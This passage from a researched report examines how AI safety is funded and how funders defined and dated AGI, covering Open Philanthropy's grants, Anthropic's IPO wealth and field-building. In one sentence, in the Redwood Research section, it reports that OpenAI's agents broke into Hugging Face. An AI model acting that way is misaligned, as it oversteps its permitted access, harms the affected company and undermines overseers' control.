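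The curves are only as good as the evaluators' knowledge, and the evaluators have little time. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025), a blogger who has evaluated applications for SFF several times, wrote that he worked far more than the required hours but still could not seriously investigate all the promising applicants and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

Large funders also pay smaller ones to choose grants for them, which people in the field call regranting. Manifund, a platform that publishes everything it does, lets selected individuals decide where to send money, sometimes within days. In 2025, with about one full-time employee, it made 234 grants totaling $6 million, slightly more grants than Coefficient Giving made. The Long-Term Future Fund supports individuals and small projects, with a median grant of about $25,000. A foundation with Coefficient Giving's procedures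 probably could not investigate grants of that size at a sensible cost.

Regranting can let more people decide which projects to fund, but the money may still come from one source. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022. A researcher whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could apply to the Fund for a second opinion, but the Fund would have had much less money to grant if Open Philanthropy had stopped supporting it. According to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, later tried to become more independent of each other.

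The terms of a grant matter as well as its size. General support lets an organisation spend the money as it thinks best, but the grant runs out after one to three years, and the organisation will still have staff to pay. A funder that provides half the budget can influence the organisation without giving orders, because its leaders know when the grant ends and that the funder will read their results before deciding on the next one. Such a funder is also hard to replace quickly, particularly if other donors take its departure as a bad sign.

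### The grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy had serious doubts about one of its grantees, MIRI. In 2012, Karnofsky had advised donors against supporting the organisation. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 "despite strong reservations about their research agenda", as it later wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

It kept the sum small for three reasons. It was not convinced that MIRI's approach was as valuable as other research on AI safety. It also found the technical quality of MIRI's work hard to judge. Finally, it had made few grants in the field, so a large one might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended.

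Only a year later, in October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because a machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction". This is a theory of how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and was regarded as outstanding both in the machine learning field and by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone like this who was comparably excited about MIRI's research. It did not publish the reviewer's name.

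The second reason was that Open Philanthropy had made several more grants in the field by then, so it worried less about what a large grant would signal.

Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable, given the balance of its technical advisers' opinions. But it now believed the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", partly because the work was so different from what everyone else was doing. The same kind of expected-value reasoning first led effective altruists to AI.

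The grant came to $1.25 million a year, and Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, which implies a budget of roughly $2.5 million. It gave another $2,652,500 over two years in 2019, before the earlier grant had run out, and $7,703,750 in 2020. Together the four grants add up to $14.6 million. (For comparison, its grant to OpenAI in 2017 was $30 million.)

Open Philanthropy made these grants to MIRI despite doubting MIRI's method, so it did not pay only for opinions it shared. But its reasons suggest that this tolerance had limits. Its original case cited MIRI's distinctive perspective and also the organisation's "value alignment with us", and the reviewer who settled the matter had to be interested in AI safety already. Open Philanthropy was open to disagreement about how to prevent a catastrophe from AGI, but its case for MIRI doesn't show how it would have treated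 a capable critic who thought the whole concern mistaken.

MIRI did not remain dependent on Open Philanthropy. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave it $15.6 million, more than Open Philanthropy's four grants combined. A gift of that size could remove much of whatever influence Open Philanthropy had gained from the prospect of renewing its grants. Few other organisations in the field have been this lucky.

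### One couple's fortune

Tuna and Moskovitz provide most of the money that Coefficient Giving hands out. Forbes India puts their giving to all causes at more than $4 billion, and the largest share has gone to global health. They still have about $11 billion in Moskovitz's name and roughly $10 billion more in their foundation.

Open Philanthropy gave 57 percent of the AI safety money from the funders in the table in 2023 and 79 percent in 2024. Its successor gave 74 percent in 2025 and should give about 57 percent in 2026. The couple also supplied part of the money listed under other names, so these percentages understate their share. But the table leaves out universities, companies and donors such as the Future of Life Institute, and including them would lower the percentages. No other donor comes close on any plausible count.

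Public money did little to change this. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the $20 million programme on AI safety that the US National Science Foundation announced for 2023 and 2024. Donors new to the cause have not made much difference either. The bulletin's compiler noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders of 2026 have all been in the field for a long time.

Companies are harder to compare because they do not publish what they spend on safety. One rough estimate for about 2023 put the combined safety spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied the size of their safety teams by twice the typical salary, to allow for other costs. By this measure, Open Philanthropy alone probably spent more on AI safety than the four companies combined. However, the estimate includes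 little for computing power, which is expensive and was abundant at the companies.

Both sums were tiny compared with the money for building AI. In 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, about 125 times what the three funders in the table gave to AI safety that year.

Campos and Schiff write that the importance of Open Philanthropy's money is hard to overstate, and that it let the funder express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels. They also report Lazar and Nelson's criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", but trace this partly to the rationalist culture around Yudkowsky, which predates Open Philanthropy's funding of the field. So the money did not create this sameness of thought, but it may have helped preserve it, because researchers who share a funder's assumptions find it easier to explain why their work matters, and those who get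 grants go on to train the next applicants.

In *The Flood*, Leicht makes a related complaint about advocacy in Washington, where he sees a handful of groups that use similar tactics and have good reason to guard their territory. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, goes further. According to Transformer, she says Coefficient Giving will not fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

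Elmore runs an organisation that did not get the money, and a funder could turn down a protest group simply because it doubts that protests work. Her charge also seems inconsistent with what Moskovitz says in public. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reposts part of a New York Times article in which he says that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier "should slow down and stop racing". However, a statement to a newspaper commits him to much less than a grant would. A list of the groups Coefficient Giving has refused, with its reasons, would settle the question, but funders rarely publish such lists.

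The couple had a financial interest in Anthropic through an early investment. In early 2025 they moved their shares into a nonprofit so that any gains would go to charity and, as Tuna told Forbes India, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They no longer stand to profit personally, but some conflict remains because the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, which makes it difficult for outsiders to see which grants its gains will pay for.

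Funders mainly respond to the criticism that funding is too concentrated by saying they want other funders to join them. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July 2026 that there was "a great deal of room for other organizations and approaches" and that he did not expect his own to be overwhelmingly dominant. The organisation changed its name in November 2025 for the same reason, to distinguish itself from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. It also reorganised its work into funds open to other donors with more than $250,000 a year to give. In the few years before, it had raised over $300 million from other donors, but that money was for global health.

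This would diversify the sources of money more than the people who decide how to spend it. If ten donors put their money into a Coefficient Giving fund, the same staff still choose the grants. A project those staff dislike needs a funder that decides separately, and the most obvious one is Tallinn's SFF. His priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI, off-switches and committees that can veto projects, all of which would restrict the companies more than they are likely to want. But estimates for 2026 put SFF's giving at about 3 percent of Coefficient Giving's.

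### Anthropic's money

The next large source of donors is the AI industry. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $80 billion, about 45 times what all the funders in the table expect to spend on AI safety that year.

Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its IPO price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL. The founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their wealth in the company was worth $112 billion at that price, up from about $38 billion in February. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth $75 billion at the IPO price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Its 5,300 employees may give too, and Anthropic matches their gifts of stock with its own shares.

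Coefficient Giving, for comparison, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. (This is about twice what Transformer's comparison in February implied, perhaps because it includes money from donors whom the organisation only advises.)

Even before the listing, people in philanthropy were trying to predict how the AI industry's wealth might affect charitable giving. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the share offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that people at the leading American AI firms intend to donate $37 billion or more a year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives Berger's figure as about $40 billion. Both figures are projections based on share prices and stated intentions. Many of Anthropic's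 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

AI safety will get only part of the $112 billion that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged. Open Philanthropy spent about 12 percent of its first $2.8 billion on AI safety. If the founders gave away 5 percent of their pledge each year and 12 percent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $670 million a year, two-thirds of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on it in 2026. The founders might well choose a larger share, since they work in AI.

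Some of the organisations that would receive this money are supposed to check Anthropic's work. In February 2026 the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. The new version recommends that major AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky, who led the revision, pointed out on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviews.

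A reviewer that owns no Anthropic stock satisfies the rule, even if its budget depends on people who own a great deal of it. Suppose that such donors provide half of its income, and it finds that a new model is dangerous. Publishing the finding could lower the share price, and with it next year's donations, and might also offend the donors. The reviewer could feel pressure to soften its report even if nobody asks it to. Long grants paid in advance, or a large group of donors with no connection to the company, would weaken this pressure. Karnofsky deserves some credit for raising this conflict of interest himself, but describing it does not resolve it.

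Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies. Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after its own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, but as far as outsiders can tell, that money comes mainly from a fortune made at Facebook, so Redwood could investigate an AI company on a budget that did not depend on the industry's share prices. Redwood better illustrates what the field could lose if new AI wealth crowds out older money. The OpenAI Foundation shows the dependence she describes more clearly. Its assets are largely a stake in OpenAI, and it may provide about 14 percent of the AI safety money in the table for 2026.

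The money could also disappear. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, asked several people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) quotes one who got an estimate of 10 percent from Anthropic's Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI, in which case a crash would make the old and new donors poorer at the same time.

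A crash of this kind would differ somewhat from the FTX collapse. Jeff Kaufman, who argued for putting poverty first in 2015 and now works in biosecurity, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations from stock that employees had earned legitimately. Charities could keep what they had already received, but they would have to find other funders to pay next year's salaries. One of the people Chen consulted thought the lost funding might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth far less if AI had stalled.

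## How funders and advocates defined and dated AGI

Funders of AGI work need some idea of what AGI is and when it might arrive. Early definitions compared machines with human minds. Later ones, including the one Open Philanthropy wrote to guide its grants, were mostly about how machines would affect the economy. This change also affected forecasts, because the predicted date depends heavily on the definition.

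### From brains to jobs

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 conference paper about nanotechnology and international security. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, quotes his definition. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. He included military operations because his subject was the danger of new weapons.

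The phrase reappeared a few years later, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book he was editing on attempts to build broadly intelligent machines. Shane Legg, who had worked for him at a start-up, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". They learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards. Most AI researchers then worked on narrow problems such as playing chess or recognising speech, and the word "general" distinguished the contributors' goal from that work. The name therefore served to gather people around a shared ambition. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

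Legg also wanted a definition that did not depend on human beings. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score was the sum of its expected rewards in every computable environment, each multiplied by 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million, so simple environments count for much more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no method can find the shortest program for every environment. But the formula does make clear that by "general" Legg meant able to achieve goals across many environments.

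Bostrom needed a higher standard than human-level ability because his argument was about a machine that people could not outwit. In his book he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The term has since spread from philosophers to companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase.

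In 2016 Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects, which had to match those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. He set aside most comparisons with minds because he wanted to know how many people AI would affect and how deeply. Whether a machine had feelings or human-like thoughts was irrelevant to that question.

He knew this definition left much to judgement and added a more detailed one that a system could meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then brings about a transition of this size. It could do the work that accounted for most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016, at roughly the cost of employing people. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

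A system that designs new drugs and materials far better than people but cannot plan a dinner party could be transformative without being an AGI. Karnofsky included such cases partly because their dangers might differ from those of a superintelligence. He also said his forecast relied on there being many possible routes to transformative AI, some of which don't require copying most of what a human brain does. Because transformative AI includes systems that aren't AGI, his 10 percent chance of it within 20 years isn't a 10 percent chance of AGI.

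Other people adopted the term "transformative AI". In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) objected that the terms "human-level AI" and "AGI" focus most concern on systems that are human-like or very general, even though less general ones might also change society dramatically.

Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that many readers also misunderstood the new term, taking it to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. He meant a much larger change, and to show its scale he charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. On these measures, the change after the original industrial revolution was far larger than anything that followed the Black Death or the two world wars.

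OpenAI's Charter, a statement of the company's principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition keeps the older term but bases it on performance at work. It leaves open whether that work includes plumbing and nursing, and whether outperforming people means doing a job better or more cheaply. METR's briefing avoids the first question by counting only non-physical work, which the AI must do at an expert level, including projects that take months.

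One advantage of economic tests is that people can observe wages and output, whereas they have argued about intelligence for more than a century. But these tests also depend on things other than the machine's abilities. In 1800, when most people in the world worked on farms, a machine that could farm better than people without supervision would have outperformed them at most economically valuable work, even if it could do nothing else. Conversely, a machine that matches people at everything could have little economic effect for years because of laws or high electricity prices.

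### A date from biology

Karnofsky's 2016 forecast relied on undocumented conversations, and he said that outsiders should not find it very convincing. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report, usually called "biological anchors", with a method that others could inspect.

Cotra began by estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she looked for comparisons in nature. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that about 10^15 operations per second would probably be enough to match the human brain. A person has lived about 10^9 seconds by age 32, so the brain performs roughly 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations in that time. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of animal evolution performed about 10^41 operations.

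Most of her other comparisons concern a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting millions or billions of numbers called parameters. She assumed the network would need to be roughly as powerful as a brain. The amount of computation needed to train it then depends on how long it must act before it gets feedback. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback immediately, but a model that runs a research project may get none for months, so it needs far more computation for each piece of feedback.

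She then gave each comparison a weight, according to how likely she thought it was to be the right guide:

| Comparison | What determines the cost of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | What a brain computes between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | Feedback within hours or days | 30% |
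| Neural network, long tasks | Feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since they first evolved | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement is higher than all of them | 10% |

Cotra then projected how much computation a developer could afford. She assumed that computing would get cheaper, that better algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and that companies would spend more on their largest training runs, up to about 1 percent of the richest country's GDP.

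A simplified example shows how this produces a date. Suppose that in 2025 a developer spends $1 billion and gets 10^17 operations per dollar, or 10^26 operations. The price of computing and the amount of computing that algorithms need each halve every two and a half years, while spending doubles every two years until it reaches about $250 billion. If a transformative model needs 10^30 operations, a developer can afford it in about 2035. If it needs 10^33, the date is about 2044, and if it needs 10^36, about 2056. Even 10^41 operations, the figure for evolution, become affordable in the 2070s. An error by a factor of 1,000 in the number of operations needed therefore moves the date by only about a decade.

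Finally, Cotra used the weighted estimates to calculate the probability of transformative AI by each year. If 40 percent of the estimates fell below what a developer could afford in a given year, the probability by that year was 40 percent. It reached 50 percent in about 2050.

The weights matter a great deal, and they are judgements. The 10^24 operations in a human lifetime would have cost about $10 million at 2020 prices, so if that figure were a good guide without adjustment, someone could already have trained a transformative model. Cotra therefore assumed that machines learn less efficiently than children, and she still gave the comparison little weight. Both choices are reasonable, but she made them partly because she knew the unadjusted answer was wrong.

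Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in 2021, arguing that the amount of computation evolution used has no known connection with the amount an engineer needs, just as the energy a bird uses is a poor guide to the fuel an aircraft needs. Earlier authors had also compared computers with brains and predicted dates that were too soon. A defender can answer that the method is most useful for setting rough limits. It would be surprising if engineers needed to repeat the whole of evolution, so the evolution estimate of 10^41 is close to a ceiling. But that ceiling falls in the 2070s, which leaves donors with half a century of possible dates.

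In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from about 18 to about 35 percent. One reason was that she had lowered the standard for what she was forecasting. She now paid more attention to when a system might be able to automate AI research, because such a system could quickly build whatever else was needed. She also thought that models trained on short tasks had turned out better than she had expected.

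By May 2026 half of Karnofsky's 20-year period had passed without a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. This does not count for or against his forecast, which gave a probability of at least 10 percent and has ten years left. Cotra's estimate of 35 percent by 2036 will also be hard to judge, because a single outcome cannot show whether 35 percent was right. A transition by then would, however, count more heavily against people who had said 1 percent.

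### Prizes for changing the funders' minds

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund published its AGI forecasts and also offered money to people who thought they were wrong. The fund gave AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60 percent chance by 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, the fund estimated a 15 percent chance that people would lose control of it and that this would cause an existential catastrophe.

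Anyone who persuaded the Fund that the risk of catastrophe was below 7 percent or above 35 percent could win $500,000. The prize was $1.5 million for an argument that moved the Fund's estimate below 3 percent or above 75 percent. The Fund was using these numbers to decide how to spend a fortune, so $1.5 million was a sensible price for learning that one of them was badly wrong. But the Fund would have had to admit its own mistake. We can't tell whether it would have done so, because FTX collapsed in November, six weeks before the deadline, and the prizes were never awarded.

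Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 with two similar questions. Entrants could write about the probability of AGI by 2043, or about the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. It offered six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, totaling $225,000. Open Philanthropy employees judged each essay by how much it informed their thinking, and an essay could win without changing anyone's probability estimate.

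Most of the winners argued that the danger was lower or further off than many in the field believed. Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish shared one of the two first prizes for an argument from interest rates. People who expect to die or become much richer soon have little reason to save. If investors expected AGI within 30 years, they would save less and borrow more, and long-term interest rates after inflation would be high, but those rates were low. Most investors may not have thought about AGI, but in that case someone who had could make money from their mistake.

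Quintin Pope won the other first prize. He argued that the rapid rise of human abilities is no evidence that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable and escape their trainers' control. One second-prize essay put the chance of AI systems deceiving their trainers by default at less than 1 percent.

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders submitted the most drastic forecast, which did not win. They listed ten things that would all have to happen for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get 0.4 percent. Multiplying many probabilities tends to give low answers. Ten steps with a 60 percent chance each, for example, give 0.6 percent. The result is too low if there are other ways to reach transformative AGI or if progress on one step makes the others easier.

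The contest shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to reward critics. Any effect on its grants, which rose in the following years, is harder to find. The judges may have been stubborn, or none of the essays may have given a good reason to spend less. An organisation can also accept that AGI will probably not come by 2043 and still think the remaining chance justifies spending a lot of money.

### Did the funder buy its own forecasts?

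The contest was an attempt to deal with the awkward fact that Open Philanthropy employed Cotra, relied on forecasts like hers to explain its priorities, and made grants to people who mostly shared them. Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* acknowledges that the organization began funding this work partly because it thought AI could be transformative. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that without the forecast, AI risk would probably still have been one of his focus areas, but not as high a priority.

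If funding had distorted the forecasts, the funded ones would probably give earlier dates than the others. The table shows the years by which several forecasters thought human-level or transformative AI had at least a 50% chance of arriving. The forecasters define it differently, so small gaps between their dates mean little.

| Forecast | Connection with the movement's funders | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
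| Legg, 2011 | Co-founder of DeepMind | About 2028 |
| Survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 2013 | Bostrom was one of its two authors | 2050 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Open Philanthropy staff | About 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, 2022 | Grant from the FTX Future Fund | About 2060 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Open Philanthropy staff | About 2040 |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Open Philanthropy has funded AI Impacts | 2047 |

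Cotra's original date was the same as the median answer of the most cited researchers seven years earlier, and more than 20 years later than Legg's. Karnofsky was also fairly cautious. The median researcher in the 2013 survey gave a 10 percent chance that AI would meet a stricter standard than "transformative AI" by 2024, 12 years before the end of Karnofsky's period.

This is decent evidence that Open Philanthropy's funding did not produce an unusually early date, but hardly any of these forecasts are independent of the movement. Bostrom's institute later received Open Philanthropy's money, and Legg had a company to promote. The surveys covered researchers whom the funders did not employ, but Karnofsky distrusted such answers because he thought the researchers had replied off the cuff and that those who took part might be unusually enthusiastic about AI. Fewer than a third of the 100 most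 cited researchers answered. Interest rates are the most independent evidence here, and they pointed to a later date.

Open Philanthropy has also funded forecasting work whose results it might not have liked. It has supported the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies how well people predict events, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which he helped to found. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, estimated various risks. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The Future Fund's estimate of 15 percent was much higher, though it is not directly comparable, because it was conditional on AGI arriving by 2070 and included catastrophes short of extinction.

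There is more reason to worry that funding skewed estimates of AGI's danger than estimates of its arrival date. Researchers with no connection to EA had given similar dates, but estimates of the danger varied by a factor of ten or more, and grants mostly went to people towards the higher end. People who thought the danger was high would be expected to apply for grants to reduce it, so this does not show that anyone changed an estimate to get a grant. But a young researcher in the field would have met many more people who put the danger at 10 percent than at 0.4 percent.

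### AGI as a term in a contract

Definitions of AGI also became commercially important when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI said that it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, and that Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. This exclusion was meant to stop an investor from owning something that OpenAI had promised would benefit all of humanity.

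According to VentureBeat, the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had arrived, using the definition in OpenAI's Charter. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to an agreement that OpenAI could partly end by declaring that it had reached AGI.

A later, undisclosed 2023 contract reportedly made the test more concrete. OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total, according to a December 2024 report by The Information quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

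This test is much easier to apply than the Charter's, but it has little to do with general intelligence. Google's parent company made about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising, and nobody took that as evidence that it had built an AGI. And if three companies built equally capable machines and undercut each other's prices, they might all fall short of $100 billion. The test did protect the investors, because they would keep their rights until they had received their profits.

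In June 2025 The Decoder relayed a report that Microsoft wanted the clause removed and was withholding its approval of OpenAI's restructuring for that reason. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early. A Reuters commentary, *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, called it almost inevitable that a theoretical debate would become a contractual dispute.

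OpenAI and Microsoft reached a compromise in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that if it declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. But its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

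The panel would have had the difficult job of ruling on a disputed concept with billions of dollars at stake. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that nobody outside knew how the panel would work or which definition it would use, and put Microsoft's share of revenue at roughly 20 percent. At that rate, a finding of AGI would have saved OpenAI $10 billion on every $50 billion of later revenue.

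On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit. GeekWire cites a report that puts the limit at $38 billion. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but OpenAI can now license that technology to others. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* attributes the renegotiation to a dispute over OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service.

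The Brazilian magazine Exame concluded that AGI's importance to the partnership is now almost entirely narrative, which is a fair description of the contract. The companies substituted dates and a sum of money for a milestone they could not define. They also removed a provision meant to keep the most powerful systems out of ordinary commerce, although by the end it protected little besides OpenAI's research methods and revenue.

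### Is AGI a useful goal, and what is AI safety?

Some researchers think that science would do better without the concept of AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because people who use it seem to share a goal when they mean different things. The OpenAI contract is a good example. The paper also argues that nobody can properly test a claim about progress towards something so vague, and that a goal can come to dominate a field through money and luck instead of merit. Researchers who aim for generality can also put off saying what a system is for and who should benefit from it. The paper recommends more specific and more varied goals, and a larger role for other disciplines and for the people whom AI affects.

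METR's briefing describes a 2023 Google DeepMind proposal, co-written by Legg, that replaces the single threshold for AGI with five levels. They run from "Emerging", for systems about as good as an unskilled person at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", for those that outperform everyone. The proposal placed the ChatGPT of the time at the lowest level. This partly answers the charge that the concept is vague, but somebody still has to choose the tasks, and their choice can reflect their own interests.

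AI safety researchers can also reply that, even if AGI is a bad goal, several rich companies are pursuing it, and anyone who thinks that unwise has more reason to study what would happen if they succeeded. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a good case against AGI as a research goal, but they don't show that the danger is unreal. Their argument is a bigger problem for the forecasts, because a date for AGI means little if forecasters have different systems in mind.

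The term "AI safety" is disputed as well. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend what they call the Safety Conception, which holds that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They suspect that most AI safety researchers would agree if asked, but many talk as if the field were only about catastrophes from future systems, or treat it as a branch of safety engineering. On either view, work on biased algorithms, invasions of privacy and misinformation seems marginal, although it too aims to reduce harm.

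The label "AI safety" matters to Harding and Kirk-Giannini because the boundaries of a field influence who works together, what gets funded and whom politicians consult as experts. In their view, someone who studies discrimination by hiring software has as much claim to be consulted when a government discusses AI safety as someone who studies superintelligence. They want people to judge each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent.

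The Safety Conception is broader than some of the definitions cited to support it. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, which set much of the field's early technical agenda, is about "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design. A face-recognition system that helps a dictator find dissidents may be working as its designers intended. Research to prevent such use is AI safety under the Safety Conception, but probably not under the 2016 definition. Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt also co-wrote the paper, so all three friends who advised Karnofsky on his forecast also helped to define the field.

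An effective altruist could accept the broad definition and still fund only work on catastrophes, because the movement already claims to judge projects on their merits. The disagreement would then be about the size of the risks, which a definition cannot settle. A broad name also makes it harder for people who work on one particular problem to find each other. Some of those who worry mainly about extinction have already stopped using the term "AI safety" for this reason. The computer scientists Andrew Critch and David Krueger proposed "AI existential safety" in 2020, and people around Yudkowsky began calling their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism".

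## Recruiting people and publicising the risk

In 2022 only about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety, so donors with hundreds of millions of dollars to give had too few people to fund. They began to pay for field-building, the deliberate use of money and organising to create a research field. EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* describes the purpose of field-building as "growing, shaping or otherwise improving" AI safety as an intellectual community.

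The basic case for field-building is that someone who gives up research to recruit two equally good researchers doubles the amount of research. *Why field builders need more skin in the game* calls this the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" and points out that if everyone followed it, nobody would do any research.

### From a reading group to a job

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues open their 2024 study of AI safety with an imaginary computer science student at an American university. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, spends time on forums where people debate the future of AI, and goes to work for a company that builds large language models. Real organisations can take a student through each of these steps.

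Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, founded in 2022, had the equivalent of about five full-time workers by 2025. In March 2024 its members wrote the questions for *AI Benchmarks* (2024), a series on the public forecasting site Metaculus about how well AI models would do on technical tests that year.

Students who want a career in AI safety can turn to 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a typical working life. It publishes career guides and a podcast, lists jobs, and gives free individual advice. Open Philanthropy has long been its largest funder. 80,000 Hours once covered a wide range of causes, but in 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on AGI.

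BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit, runs the best-known online course, in which students read set texts and discuss them in small groups. According to *Field Building Analysis*, a page on a wiki about AI risk, BlueDot's own analysis found that 37 percent of its 2022 students went on to work full-time in AI safety. People who sign up for such a course often want the career already, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many of the 37 percent would have entered the field anyway.

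Our student would probably also post her ideas on LessWrong. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the Forum's moderators say a job in alignment is not enough to be admitted.

The next step is a fellowship. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs people at the start of their careers with experienced researchers. Applications rose about 20-fold in three years, and its acceptance rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. *Field Building Analysis* puts the cost of each career change at between $5,000 and $40,000, with intensive programmes like MATS at the expensive end. Since $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life, $40,000 spent on one researcher has to do as much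 good as saving eight people from malaria to be an equally good use of the money.

Finally, the recruit looks for a job at a company like Anthropic or a nonprofit like METR. METR's staff include former employees of Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. A small circle of donors close to EA also pays for much of the training, including MATS. A recruit could therefore get her first reading list, career advice, fellowship and salary from organisations with the same donors. This system trains people quickly, but few of those who assess her will doubt that the risk from AGI is real.

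### How large the field became

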